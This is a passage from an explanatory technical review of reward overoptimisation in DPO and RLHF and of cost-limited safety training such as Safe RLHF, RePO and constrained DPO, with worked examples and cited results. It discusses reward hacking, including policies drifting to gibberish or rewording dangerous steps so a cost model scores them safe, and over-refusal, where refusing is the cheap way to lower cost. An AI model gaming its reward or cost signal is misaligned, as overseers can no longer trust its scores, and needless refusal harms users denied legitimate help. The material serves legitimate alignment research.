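In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) removed this ambiguity by using one gold reward model both to label pairs of Reddit summaries and to judge the trained models. They used a newer base model, Llama-3.2-3B, and trained for two passes over the data. At β = 0.01, DPO still overoptimised, as did versions with an added imitation term or a length correction. These methods peaked after 30 to 40% of the data and then got worse as the divergence grew. The rise and fall therefore can't be due only to GPT-4 or the Pythia models.

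### Two routes to overoptimisation

Gleave was right that overoptimisation would survive the removal of the reward model, but it comes about differently.

In RLHF, the policy keeps producing new responses for the reward model to score. A reward model is least reliable on responses unlike those it was trained on. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that reward hacking often begins when the reward model overrates such responses. If the policy happens to produce an overrated response, reinforcement learning makes that response more likely and moves the policy further toward similar ones.

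DPO does not search this way. Its policy can instead drift towards responses that nobody has judged, as in the earlier example where gibberish took 90% of the probability without changing the loss. RLHF would shift probability to the gibberish only if the reward model greatly overrated it, but this can happen in DPO without any such error.

Rafailov and colleagues showed this kind of drift in a toy problem where a small network picks one of three actions at each step. They trained it to imitate one sequence of actions, then gave it a single comparison in which that sequence beat another. DPO, IPO and SLiC all lowered the probability of both sequences in the comparison and moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that appeared nowhere in the data.

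Nguyen and colleagues explain why the restraint built into DPO fails. With $h$ again for the shift in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one, the loss on a pair near the start of training is approximately

$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta h}{2} + \frac{\beta^2 h^2}{8}$$

The middle term favours the preferred response, and the last term restrains the change. If the pairs come from the current policy, the last term's gradient points, on average, in the same direction as the KL penalty's, so DPO has a working penalty. But offline pairs come from an older model. As the policy moves away from that model, the last term restrains changes only on the old responses, and it can even push probability away from them and towards responses outside the data. In an example with four responses and a small β, the last term's gradient sometimes pointed against that of the true KL penalty.

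Their solution weights each pair by how likely the current policy is to produce its two responses relative to the reference model, and caps extreme weights. As the policy becomes less likely to produce the responses in the dataset, the weights shrink and training nearly stops. At β = 0.01, this happened at a divergence of about 30 nats, and the summaries didn't get worse with further training. On Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred the resulting model's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 74% of the time, compared with 71% for DPO. χPO, which uses a chi-squared penalty, also avoided overoptimisation on the summaries.

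During reinforcement learning, the policy generates the responses that the reward model overrates, so people can label them and correct the reward model, as Greenblatt argued. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but that each round brings a smaller improvement. Offline DPO generates no responses during training, so developers have to generate and check them separately to notice the drift.

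### Which method overoptimises more?

The evidence is mixed. Nguyen and colleagues report that both online and offline methods overoptimised in 2024 experiments by Tang and colleagues, and that offline methods lost more quality as the divergence grew. Neither the quality nor the coverage of the offline data convincingly explained the difference.

But RLHF can also perform worse than DPO. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), PPO performed poorly on Alpaca-7B because of severe overoptimisation, while DPO improved the same model. This supports Greenblatt's position in a narrow sense, since DPO can't exploit a reward model it doesn't use. The paper treats DPO's tendencies to overfit its data and to favour responses outside that data as a separate kind of overoptimisation. Which method performs better probably depends on the quality of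 the reward model. A poor one has more errors for reinforcement learning to exploit, while a good one used with fresh samples can prevent the drift towards responses outside the data seen in DPO.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports no consistent sign of reward hacking after several rounds of DPO, with researchers improving the training responses between rounds. The models' scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and truthfulness stayed largely stable. This suggests that the models kept their general abilities, but such tests are poorly suited to detecting whether a model has learned to pad its answers.

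### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

A theoretical result from 2026 helps to explain why removing the reward model can't remove the problem entirely. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much true quality a policy can gain from $M$ comparisons if its KL divergence from the reference model is at most $K$. In their model, the quality of each response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a share $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. They prove that the average gain is at most

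$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

For any positive number $t$, the gain can't exceed $K/t + t\sigma^2/2$. Choosing $t$ to minimise this bound gives $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This would explain the observation that reward at first rises roughly with the square root of the divergence.

The limit on data comes from the fact that comparisons provide information only about the responses they include. With $p = 0.01$:

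| Comparisons | Most divergence worth using (nats) | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 2.5σ |
| 1,000,000 | 9.9 | 4.5σ |

A thousand times as much data raises the largest possible gain by only 80%. Once there is plenty of data, each tenfold increase adds about 2.3 nats to the useful divergence from the reference model. Diverging further than that can't raise the largest possible gain, but it can still do harm.

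The proof covers any policy that learns from the comparisons, with or without a reward model, so DPO faces the same limit. However, the proof assumes that one response's quality reveals nothing about another's. Real networks generalise between similar responses, so they could learn more from the same data.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula by updating the 2022 experiment. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, then trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels. The formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation in gold scores. The researchers optimised with best-of-$n$ and by reweighting the policy's responses, so the experiment doesn't directly test DPO.

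### What newer studies leave open

The experiments on newer models confirm that direct preference training can overoptimise, but they provide much less evidence about whether larger models resist it. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (October 2026) still relies on the Pythia experiments for the effect of model size in direct methods. The review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists how preference learning scales with model size as an open question. Gold-model experiments remain common but often use small policies, such as those in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which have at most 3 billion parameters. The improvement from 1 to 6.9 billion parameters is encouraging, but it isn't safe to assume that it continues in models hundreds of times larger.

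If a reward model chooses or labels the pairs for DPO, its mistakes can also end up in the data. Some developers also follow DPO with reinforcement learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that in reasoning models, conservative offline training (with a large β) amplifies reward hacking during later online training. Keeping the policy close to the reference model during DPO may therefore make the next stage of training more vulnerable to reward hacking.

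## How does a cost limit change what the model is trained to do?

In the drain example, a cost limit caps how often the policy can give the dangerous answer C. The refusal A and the safe answer B each have a cost of −1 and C has a cost of 3, so the policy's average cost is −1 plus four times the probability of C. If the limit τ is zero, the policy can give C at most 25% of the time. The RLHF policy at β = 1 gives C 31.8% of the time and has an average cost of 0.27, so it exceeds the limit.

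### Turning the limit into a price

The usual way to enforce the limit is to put a price λ on each point of cost. The Lagrangian is the RLHF objective minus the charge for exceeding the limit:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = \mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Suppose one player chooses the policy to make $L$ as large as possible, and then a second player chooses λ to make it as small as possible. If the policy's average cost is above τ, the second player can lower $L$ without bound by raising λ. If the average cost is below τ, any positive λ would increase $L$, so the second player sets λ to zero, and $L$ equals the RLHF objective. The first player's best choice is therefore the policy with the highest RLHF objective among those that meet the cost limit.

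In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) reverse the order in which the players move. This works as long as some policy has an average cost strictly below the limit, as always refusing would for the drain prompt. Developers can then work out the best policy for each λ and look for the right λ separately.

For a given λ, $r - \lambda c$ is just another reward, and $\lambda\tau$ is a constant that doesn't affect the choice of policy. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty therefore still applies:

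$$\pi_\lambda(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big((r(y) - \lambda c(y))/\beta\big)}{Z_\lambda}$$

In the drain example, the penalty lowers C's score by 4λ relative to the other two responses. Without the penalty, at β = 1, multiplying each response's reference probability by exp(reward) gives 0.50 for A, 1.09 for B and 0.74 for C. For C to have a quarter of the total, its product must be a third of the other two combined, so $0.739\,e^{-4\lambda} = 0.529$, which gives a λ of about 0.083.

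| Objective at β = 1 | A: refusal | B: useful and safe | C: harmful | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise reward | 21.5% | 46.7% | 31.8% | 1.10 | 0.27 |
| Maximise reward, average cost at most 0 | 23.6% | 51.4% | 25.0% | 1.01 | 0 |
| Minimise cost | 55.4% | 44.4% | 0.2% | 0.45 | −0.99 |

Pure cost minimisation almost eliminates C but does not favour the useful answer. A and B have the same cost, so they keep the 5-to-4 ratio they had in the reference model, and the average reward drops below the reference model's 0.60. Under a cost limit, reward still determines the split between A and B of the probability that C loses, so about two thirds of it goes to B.

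The limit also makes a weaker KL penalty more useful. Without a limit, B never rises above about 47%, because lowering β lets C take over. With the limit in place, lowering β mostly replaces refusals with B:

| β | λ | A: refusal | B: useful and safe | C: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 23.6% | 51.4% | 25.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | 10.9% | 64.1% | 25.0% |
| 0.25 | 0.23 | 1.7% | 73.3% | 25.0% |

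C stays at 25% throughout because a limit on average cost allows some harmful answers if enough others are safe. A stricter limit of −0.9 would hold C to 2.5%, with B at 66.8% for β = 1.

### Finding λ during training

Nobody knows the right λ in advance, so training adjusts it according to how far the average cost is from the limit:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(\mathbb{E}[c] - \tau)\big)$$

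Here η is a step size. With η = 0.1 and λ starting at zero, the average cost of 0.27 raises λ to 0.027. The best policy for that λ has an average cost of 0.18, which raises λ to 0.045. The next step raises λ to 0.057, and it then approaches 0.083 in ever smaller steps.

This assumes that training finds the best policy before each change in λ. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) explains that practical methods alternate between partly improving the policy and adjusting λ. They also have to estimate costs from samples. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a common arrangement with two critics, one predicting reward and the other cost. An action with a higher cost than the cost critic predicted becomes less likely, by an amount that depends on λ.

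Alternating updates can be unstable. If λ keeps rising while the policy is still responding to earlier increases, training can overshoot the limit and then swing back. Huang and colleagues avoid this by finding λ before they train the policy. They use the highest value of the Lagrangian that any policy can reach at each λ, which for a single prompt is

$$D(\lambda) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big((r(y) - \lambda(c(y) - \tau))/\beta\big)\Big]$$

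The right λ minimises $D$. In the drain example, $D$ is 0.844 at λ = 0, 0.833 at λ = 0.083 and 0.852 at λ = 0.2. Developers can estimate $D$ from the reference model's responses alone, averaging over prompts, because the formula doesn't involve the policy being trained. They then train the policy once on $r - \lambda c$ with λ fixed, as in ordinary RLHF.

### How a limit differs from a fixed penalty

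The last step of that procedure is training with a fixed penalty. A developer who happened to choose a penalty weight of 0.083 would get the same policy as one who set a limit of zero, so the two methods differ only when circumstances change:

| Situation | C with fixed λ = 0.083 | C with the limit | λ with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example, β = 1 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.083 |
| C's reward rises from 2 to 4 | 71.1% | 25.0% | 0.58 |
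| β rises from 1 to 2 | 16.6% | 19.0% | 0 |

If raters find C even more impressive and its reward rises to 4, the fixed penalty is far too small and C becomes the most likely response. With a cost limit, λ rises to 0.58, which exactly offsets the extra reward. This protects against errors in the reward model, but only if the cost model still scores C as harmful.

At β = 2, the ordinary RLHF policy already meets the limit, with an average cost of −0.24, so λ is zero and the limit doesn't change the policy. C still makes up 19% of answers, and the limit does nothing to reduce that share. A fixed penalty, by contrast, continues to reduce cost even when the policy already meets the limit.

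That extra pressure can encourage refusals. Suppose the cost model scores A at −2 because refusing looks safer than giving any advice. With a fixed penalty weight of 1 and β = 1, the refusal rate rises from 31% to 55%, even though B is no more dangerous than before. The limit adds no such pressure if the policy already meets it.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use limits for non-negotiable requirements, partly because in some problems no fixed weight leads to the constrained solution. This happens in the drain example without a KL penalty. The best policy under the limit gives B 75% of the time and C 25%. With a fixed weight, the best policy always gives C if the weight is below 0.25 and always gives B if it is above 0.25. At exactly 0.25 the two are equally good, so any mixture of them is optimal. The KL penalty removes this problem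 for an ideal policy, because each weight then leads to exactly one mixture. This isn't guaranteed for a real network, because the objective isn't concave in the network's parameters.

Their other arguments apply with or without a KL penalty. A weight sets how reward trades off against cost without fixing the resulting level of cost, so developers have to find a suitable weight by trial and error. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of making half of a network's parameters zero, which took seven training runs with fixed penalty weights but can take one with a constraint. They also trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none came within a percentage point of the target. When they used the same 20 values as step sizes for λ, 15 did. At the target, the classifier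 was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good weight, but the step size needed less tuning.

Cost limits also make it easier to hold developers to account. Others can check whether the finished model meets a limit, and relaxing the limit is a visible change. Lowering a penalty weight can have the same effect, but it looks like routine tuning.

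Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty is more suitable when there is no clear threshold, or when the aim is to discourage something rather than rule it out. They also note that meeting a limit on the training data doesn't guarantee meeting it on new data, although penalties have the same problem.

A fixed weight can also work if the penalty applies only above the limit. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a penalty proportional to $\max(0, \mathbb{E}[c] - \tau)$. In the drain example, a weight of 1 would hold C at 25% whether its reward was 2 or 4, because 1 is larger than the λ needed in either case. The paper uses a fixed weight instead of adjusting λ during training because the theoretical guarantees for adjusting λ hold only on average over training, and developers can't usefully average the parameters of a large model.

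An adjustable λ can behave like a fixed penalty if developers cap it. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) caps the multiplier in its language-model experiment. If the cap were 0.5 in the drain example and C's reward were 4, λ would stop below the required 0.58 and C would rise to 31.8%. Without a cap, λ may grow indefinitely, which Ramirez and colleagues say often means that no policy can meet the limit.

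Limits can apply to rewards as well as costs. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz et al., 2024) combines several reward models, using Lagrange multipliers as their weights. The multipliers adjust during training to keep each score within the range where it is a good guide to quality. This addresses overoptimisation directly, because training stops pushing a score up once it reaches the end of that range.

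### Where the zero comes from

All of this depends on the cost model having a meaningful zero, which comparisons can't provide because they fix only the differences between scores. Adding or subtracting 1 from every cost in the drain example changes none of the predicted comparisons, but completely changes the effect of a limit at zero:

| Change to every cost | A and B | C | Highest share of C allowed | Best policy at β = 1 |
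|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 | 0 | 4 | 0% | A 31.5%, B 68.5%, C 0% |
| None | −1 | 3 | 25% | A 23.6%, B 51.4%, C 25.0% |
| Subtract 1 | −2 | 2 | 50% | A 21.5%, B 46.7%, C 31.8% |

If we add 1 to every cost, any use of C breaks the limit. No policy can then have an average cost below zero, so λ would have to grow forever. If we subtract 1 instead, the limit has no effect.

Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, fixes the zero by adding the raters' safe and unsafe labels to the cost model's loss. For a pair in which $y_1$ is the more harmful response, the loss is

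$$-\log \sigma\big(c(y_1) - c(y_2)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_1 c(y_1)\big) - \log \sigma\big(s_2 c(y_2)\big)$$

where $s$ is 1 for a response labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The other two push unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it.

Dai and colleagues show that the safety labels also fit the Bradley-Terry model. A response $y_0$ on the border between safe and unsafe has a cost of zero. The probability that another response $y$ is more harmful than $y_0$ is $\sigma(c(y) - 0) = \sigma(c(y))$. Labelling $y$ unsafe is therefore equivalent to judging it more harmful than $y_0$. Nobody has to write $y_0$, because the formula uses only its cost.

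If the model fits the labels well, C's cost of 3 means that raters would call C unsafe 95% of the time, while a response with a cost of −1 would be called unsafe 27% of the time. Like the reward scale, the cost scale reflects how consistently raters agree, not how much damage a response would do.

To test whether the labels were necessary, Dai and colleagues trained another cost model on the first round's harmlessness comparisons alone:

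| Training data | Accuracy on comparisons | Accuracy on safety labels |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 69.5% | 55.4% |
| Comparisons and safety labels | 74.5% | 95.6% |

Without the labels, the costs the model assigned to safe and unsafe responses overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. This was partly because both responses were safe or both were unsafe in about 85% of the first-round pairs, so comparing them revealed little about the boundary between safe and unsafe. The labels also improved the model's accuracy on the comparisons.

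A developer without safety labels can still set a relative limit. Huang and colleagues require the policy to be safer than the reference model by a chosen margin. Adding a constant to every cost changes the average costs of the policy and the reference model equally, so it doesn't affect the requirement. In the drain example, the reference model has an average cost of −0.6. Requiring the policy's average cost to be no higher would limit C to 10%, its original share, and raise B to 61.7%. But the protection this gives depends on how safe the reference model is. If the reference model gave C half the time, the same requirement would allow the policy to do so too.

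### The Safe RLHF experiment

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. They started from their own reproduction of Alpaca-7B, an early chat model based on the first version of Llama, and trained it for three rounds. In each round, they sampled responses from the latest model, had crowdworkers label them, and trained new reward and cost models before training the policy. From the second round on, researchers also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers and added the successful ones to the data.

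On the team's evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. In human evaluators' comparisons, the third-round model led the original by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, those leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

This is strong evidence that the whole procedure worked on that model, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the limit. Between rounds, the researchers collected new labels, added harder prompts and replaced the reference model with the previous round's policy. They also lowered the limit from 0 in the first round to −3 in the other two. If the costs matched the labels exactly, raters would call a response with a cost of −3 unsafe about 5% of the time. Training with a fixed penalty and three similar rounds of new data might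 also have made the model much safer.

A more direct test compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed penalty weights:

| Fixed weight on cost | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.5 | Favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness |
| 1 and 2 | Improved less than Safe RLHF |
| 5, 10 and 100 | Favoured harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness |

In theory, a fixed weight equal to the final λ should produce the same policy if both methods use the same KL penalty and training finds the optimum. Safe RLHF's advantage must therefore come from gaps between the weights tested, how λ changed during training, or other differences between the methods.

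The KL penalty may be one such difference. Safe RLHF divides the combined objective by 1 + λ, which scales down reward and cost but leaves the KL penalty at full strength. The paper's formula for the fixed-penalty score doesn't include this division. If the researchers trained with that formula and the same β, a weight of 100 would have made the KL penalty almost irrelevant, so some of those policies may have drifted further from the reference model. In the drain example, the division would only lower B from 51.4% to 50.3%.

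Safe RLHF also doesn't quite follow the theory when the limit is slack. It updates the logarithm of λ by an amount proportional to λ, which keeps λ above zero and makes it fall more slowly as it shrinks. With the first round's settings, if the average cost stayed one point below the limit, λ would take about 100 updates to fall from 1 to 0.5. The standard update with the same step size would bring λ to zero in that time. Training can therefore keep pushing cost down long after the policy has met the limit.

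Dai and colleagues also tested what happens when raters judge usefulness and harm together. Using the first round's responses, they collected a single overall preference for each pair and trained a model with ordinary RLHF. Crowdworkers agreed with one another less often on the overall preference:

| Question | Agreement between crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| Which response is more helpful? | 69.00% |
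| Safety | 66.53% |
| Which response is better overall? | 61.65% |

In quality checks, researchers approved at least 90% of the separate judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, but less than 80% of the overall ones. The model trained on overall preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than with Safe RLHF. These results support asking about the two qualities separately, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the cost limit, because the comparison changed both the labels and the training objective. Training with a fixed penalty on cost, instead of a limit, also uses separate labels.

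In a final test, using the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost improved harmlessness much less than using the cost model did, which suggests that the harmlessness comparisons were useful as well as the labels. A classifier learns whether a response is safe, while comparisons also show which of two unsafe responses is worse, so they can guide the policy before it starts to produce safe responses.

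For every method, the researchers used a small human evaluation and their own reward and cost models to find the point in training just before overoptimisation, then evaluated the model from that point. This makes the comparison fairer, but the results don't show whether a cost limit would prevent overoptimisation if training continued. The evaluation prompts also centred on safety, so they are a weak test of whether the model had started refusing ordinary requests.

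Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, later used Safe RLHF as a baseline for their own method and argued that it can make models too cautious. GPT-4o rated the responses of three newer models:

| Model trained with Safe RLHF | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Helpfulness with the four other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.36 | 7.48 | 5.24 to 5.64 |
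| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.94 | 8.44 | 5.42 to 6.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.40 | 8.47 | 4.73 to 4.97 |

Safe RLHF made Mistral clearly less helpful than the other methods did, but on the larger Llama model it ranked second of the five methods for helpfulness. A cost limit doesn't push a policy that already meets it to become more cautious, so the poor result on Mistral probably comes from training details, such as a limit that was too strict, a λ that fell too slowly or an inaccurate reward model.

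## Where do cost limits fail, and what has been proposed instead?

A limit on average cost doesn't control how harm is spread across responses. In the drain example, a limit of zero still allows the dangerous answer C a quarter of the time, and averaging over different prompts allows even more. Suppose half of all users ask for a poem, every poem has a cost of −3, and the other half ask about the drain. The policy could answer every drain question with C, which has a cost of 3, and the average would be exactly zero. At β = 0.25, RLHF without a limit answers drain questions with C 93% of the time, which already meets the limit, so adding it would change nothing.

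A model can meet a limit on average cost while producing many unsafe responses, because its safe responses offset them. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They took a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe, and found that further training under the average limit did not make it safer. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) report a model with an average cost of −0.58 and a spread of 16.7 in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*. The model meets a limit of zero, but if its costs are roughly normally distributed, close to half of its responses have costs above zero and are therefore unsafe.

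### Penalising each harmful answer

Peng and colleagues' remedy, rectified policy optimisation (RePO), changes what training averages. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, c)\big]$$

A safe response counts as zero however low its cost, so it can't offset a harmful one. The weight λ keeps rising as long as any sampled response is unsafe, until it reaches a cap. In the drain example at β = 1, a λ of 1 reduces C to 2.3% and a λ of 2 reduces it to 0.1%. B is at about 67 to 68% in both cases.

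The researchers compared RePO with Safe RLHF. The cost model and GPT-4 judged responses to different sets of prompts:

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
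| Llama-3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

On Llama, RePO also had a much lower average cost, so a stricter average limit might have closed some of the gap. The Alpaca results are better evidence for the remedy, because the average costs are close and RePO still cut the unsafe share from 9.4% to 3.9%. But that comparison used the model that Dai and colleagues had published, so other details of training may have differed.

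### Limiting the worst answers

Another option is to limit the upper end of the cost distribution. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, propose a method called RAD, which compares the policy with the reference model at every quantile of cost, from the safest responses to the most harmful. If $Q(q)$ is the cost that a share $q$ of responses stays below, the policy must satisfy

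$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{ref}}(q) - Q_\pi(q)\big)\,dq \ \ge\ \kappa$$

The weights $w$ determine which quantiles matter, and κ is the required improvement. If all the weight is on the worst tenth of responses, RAD controls their average cost, which is known in finance as conditional value at risk (CVaR). The reference model in the drain example gives C 10% of the time, so its worst tenth has an average cost of 3. Requiring an improvement of 3 points would limit C to 2.5% of responses. Because RAD uses only differences between costs, it also doesn't need a meaningful zero.

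The formula includes improvements but leaves out quantiles where the policy has become worse. With equal weights, safety compensation could therefore still occur, with the policy making its safest answers even safer and its worst answers more harmful. The guarantee holds only if no quantile gets worse, and the researchers say training typically approaches this condition.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained with several weightings. With CVaR weights, the cost model rated 97% of responses safe, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, even though the average cost was higher. This is direct evidence that average cost is a poor guide to how often a model is unsafe. The results depended on the weighting, since putting nearly all the weight on a single quantile gave only 88% safe responses. Both versions had lower reward than Safe RLHF.

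The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR model less harmful than Safe RLHF in 29% of comparisons and more harmful in 25%, a difference well within the variation between runs. For a version that gives steadily more weight to worse responses, the figures were 30% and 21%.

### Guarantees about the average

A policy that seems to meet an average cost limit may still exceed it, because developers estimate the average from a sample. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) address this with HC-RLHF in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. During training, HC-RLHF adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average, so the policy has to keep its average cost below the limit by a margin. It then runs a safety test on held-out prompts and returns the model only if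 a statistical upper bound on its average cost is within the limit.

With 1,000 test responses and a permitted error rate of 10%, a drain policy would fail if it gave C 25% of the time but pass if it gave C 23% of the time. HC-RLHF guards against sampling error but still allows safety compensation.

In 30 runs on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a permitted failure rate of 10%, every model passed the test and none turned out to exceed the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 runs without a failure would occur only about 4% of the time. In a single comparison at each of five limits, HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12.

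The guarantee holds only if users' prompts resemble those in the test, and adversarial users can easily write ones that don't. The researchers also trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues used to anchor the zero point, so a score of zero has no fixed meaning. The test can show with 90% confidence that the average score is below zero, but it can't show that zero separates safe responses from unsafe ones.

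*Certifiable Safe RLHF* proves a different guarantee for its fixed penalty. Average cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if the penalty weight is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. In the drain example, keeping the excess to 0.1 or less requires a weight of 20 under this formula, although any weight above 0.083 would be enough at β = 1. The researchers chose a moderate weight by experiment and didn't calculate the largest possible reward, so the guarantee doesn't cover the models they trained.

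This penalty also applies to an average, because the researchers expected a limit on every response to make training brittle. But their cost model scores responses from 0 to 1, which limits how much safe responses can offset harmful ones. If the average is at most 0.1, no more than 20% of responses can score above 0.5. In Safe RLHF, where the scale is unbounded, a few extremely low costs can offset any number of harmful answers.

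### When the cost model is wrong

All these limits apply to a learned score, so training can exploit errors in the cost model just as it can in a reward model. Suppose a second version of C gives the same dangerous steps in soothing language, and the cost model scores it at −1. Training under the limit would then move probability from the original C to the reworded one. Peng and colleagues mention a cruder possibility, in which the policy writes meaningless text that scores well with both models.

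*Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that the cost model in Safe RLHF reacts to words more than to meaning. The cost model gave an unsafe score to a reply that called social engineering dangerous and told the user not to attempt it. The policy trained with Safe RLHF answered a question about money laundering by calling it illegal and then describing a way to do it.

The paper also argues that comparisons can push the cost of a safe response above zero, since five responses supply ten comparisons but only five safety labels. This counts each label once, but Dai and colleagues' loss applies both responses' labels in every comparison. Under that loss, a model that fits the data exactly never gives a positive cost to a response labelled safe.

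The remedy in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* is a classifier trained only on safety labels. Human evaluators judged the resulting policy less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 677 comparisons and more harmful in 455. They also found it more helpful, by 602 to 503. The researchers changed both the cost model and the penalty, so these results can't show which change helped.

### Refusal as the easy way out

Refusing is often the easiest way to reduce a learned cost. The same few sentences suit almost any prompt, and the reference model may already use them often. In the drain example, always refusing requires a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the reference model, while always giving B requires 0.92. A refusal also contains little that a cost model could penalise, so it may be scored as much safer than a harmless but detailed answer.

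Under an average limit, that scoring error can increase refusals and harmful answers together. With β = 0.5 and a limit of zero:

| Cost of a refusal | A: refusal | B: useful and safe | C: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10.9% | 64.1% | 25.0% |
| −3 | 15.2% | 52.2% | 32.6% |

Each refusal, with a cost of −3, offsets the cost of one dangerous answer, so probability shifts from B to both. RePO avoids this by treating negative costs as zero.

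XSTest measures over-refusal directly. It has 250 harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as questions about how to "kill" a computer program, and 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, human evaluators judged the responses of both policies:

| Policy | Harmless prompts handled correctly | Unsafe prompts correctly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 221 of 250 | 179 of 200 |
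| Certifiable Safe RLHF | 225 of 250 | 191 of 200 |

Safe RLHF therefore refused at most 12% of the harmless prompts, which is a real problem for users but far from refusing them all. The second policy refused more of the unsafe prompts without refusing more of the harmless ones, so a stronger safety signal doesn't have to increase over-refusal.

The Safe RLHF cost model's scores differed sharply from the human evaluators' judgements. The Safe RLHF policy handled only 18 of the harmless prompts correctly according to those scores. The size of this difference is hard to interpret because the same paper reports that the cost model rated only 9% of the policy's responses to another set of prompts as safe, whereas Peng and colleagues found 91% on their own prompts. Harder prompts could explain part of the gap, but the two teams may also have scaled the scores differently.

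### Limits inside preference losses

Constrained DPO, proposed by Liu and colleagues, adds a limit on average cost to preference training. Reward and cost models score both responses in each pair, and the Bradley-Terry formula converts the combined scores $r - \lambda c$ into new preference labels for a given λ. In the drain example, a λ of 0.4 would cut the share of labels favouring C over B from 73% to 35%. Ordinary DPO then trains the policy on these labels. The developers measure the average cost of the policy's responses, adjust λ, and run DPO again.

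With enough data and exact training, this leads to the same policy as constrained RLHF. In practice, Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B at two values of λ and compared the results with a published Safe RLHF model:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| DPO on helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |
| Constrained DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
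| Safe RLHF | 0.39 | −11.64 |

Constrained DPO earned much more reward within the cost limit than Safe RLHF did. But the Safe RLHF model started from Alpaca-7B, an older base model, and its cost was far below the limit, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

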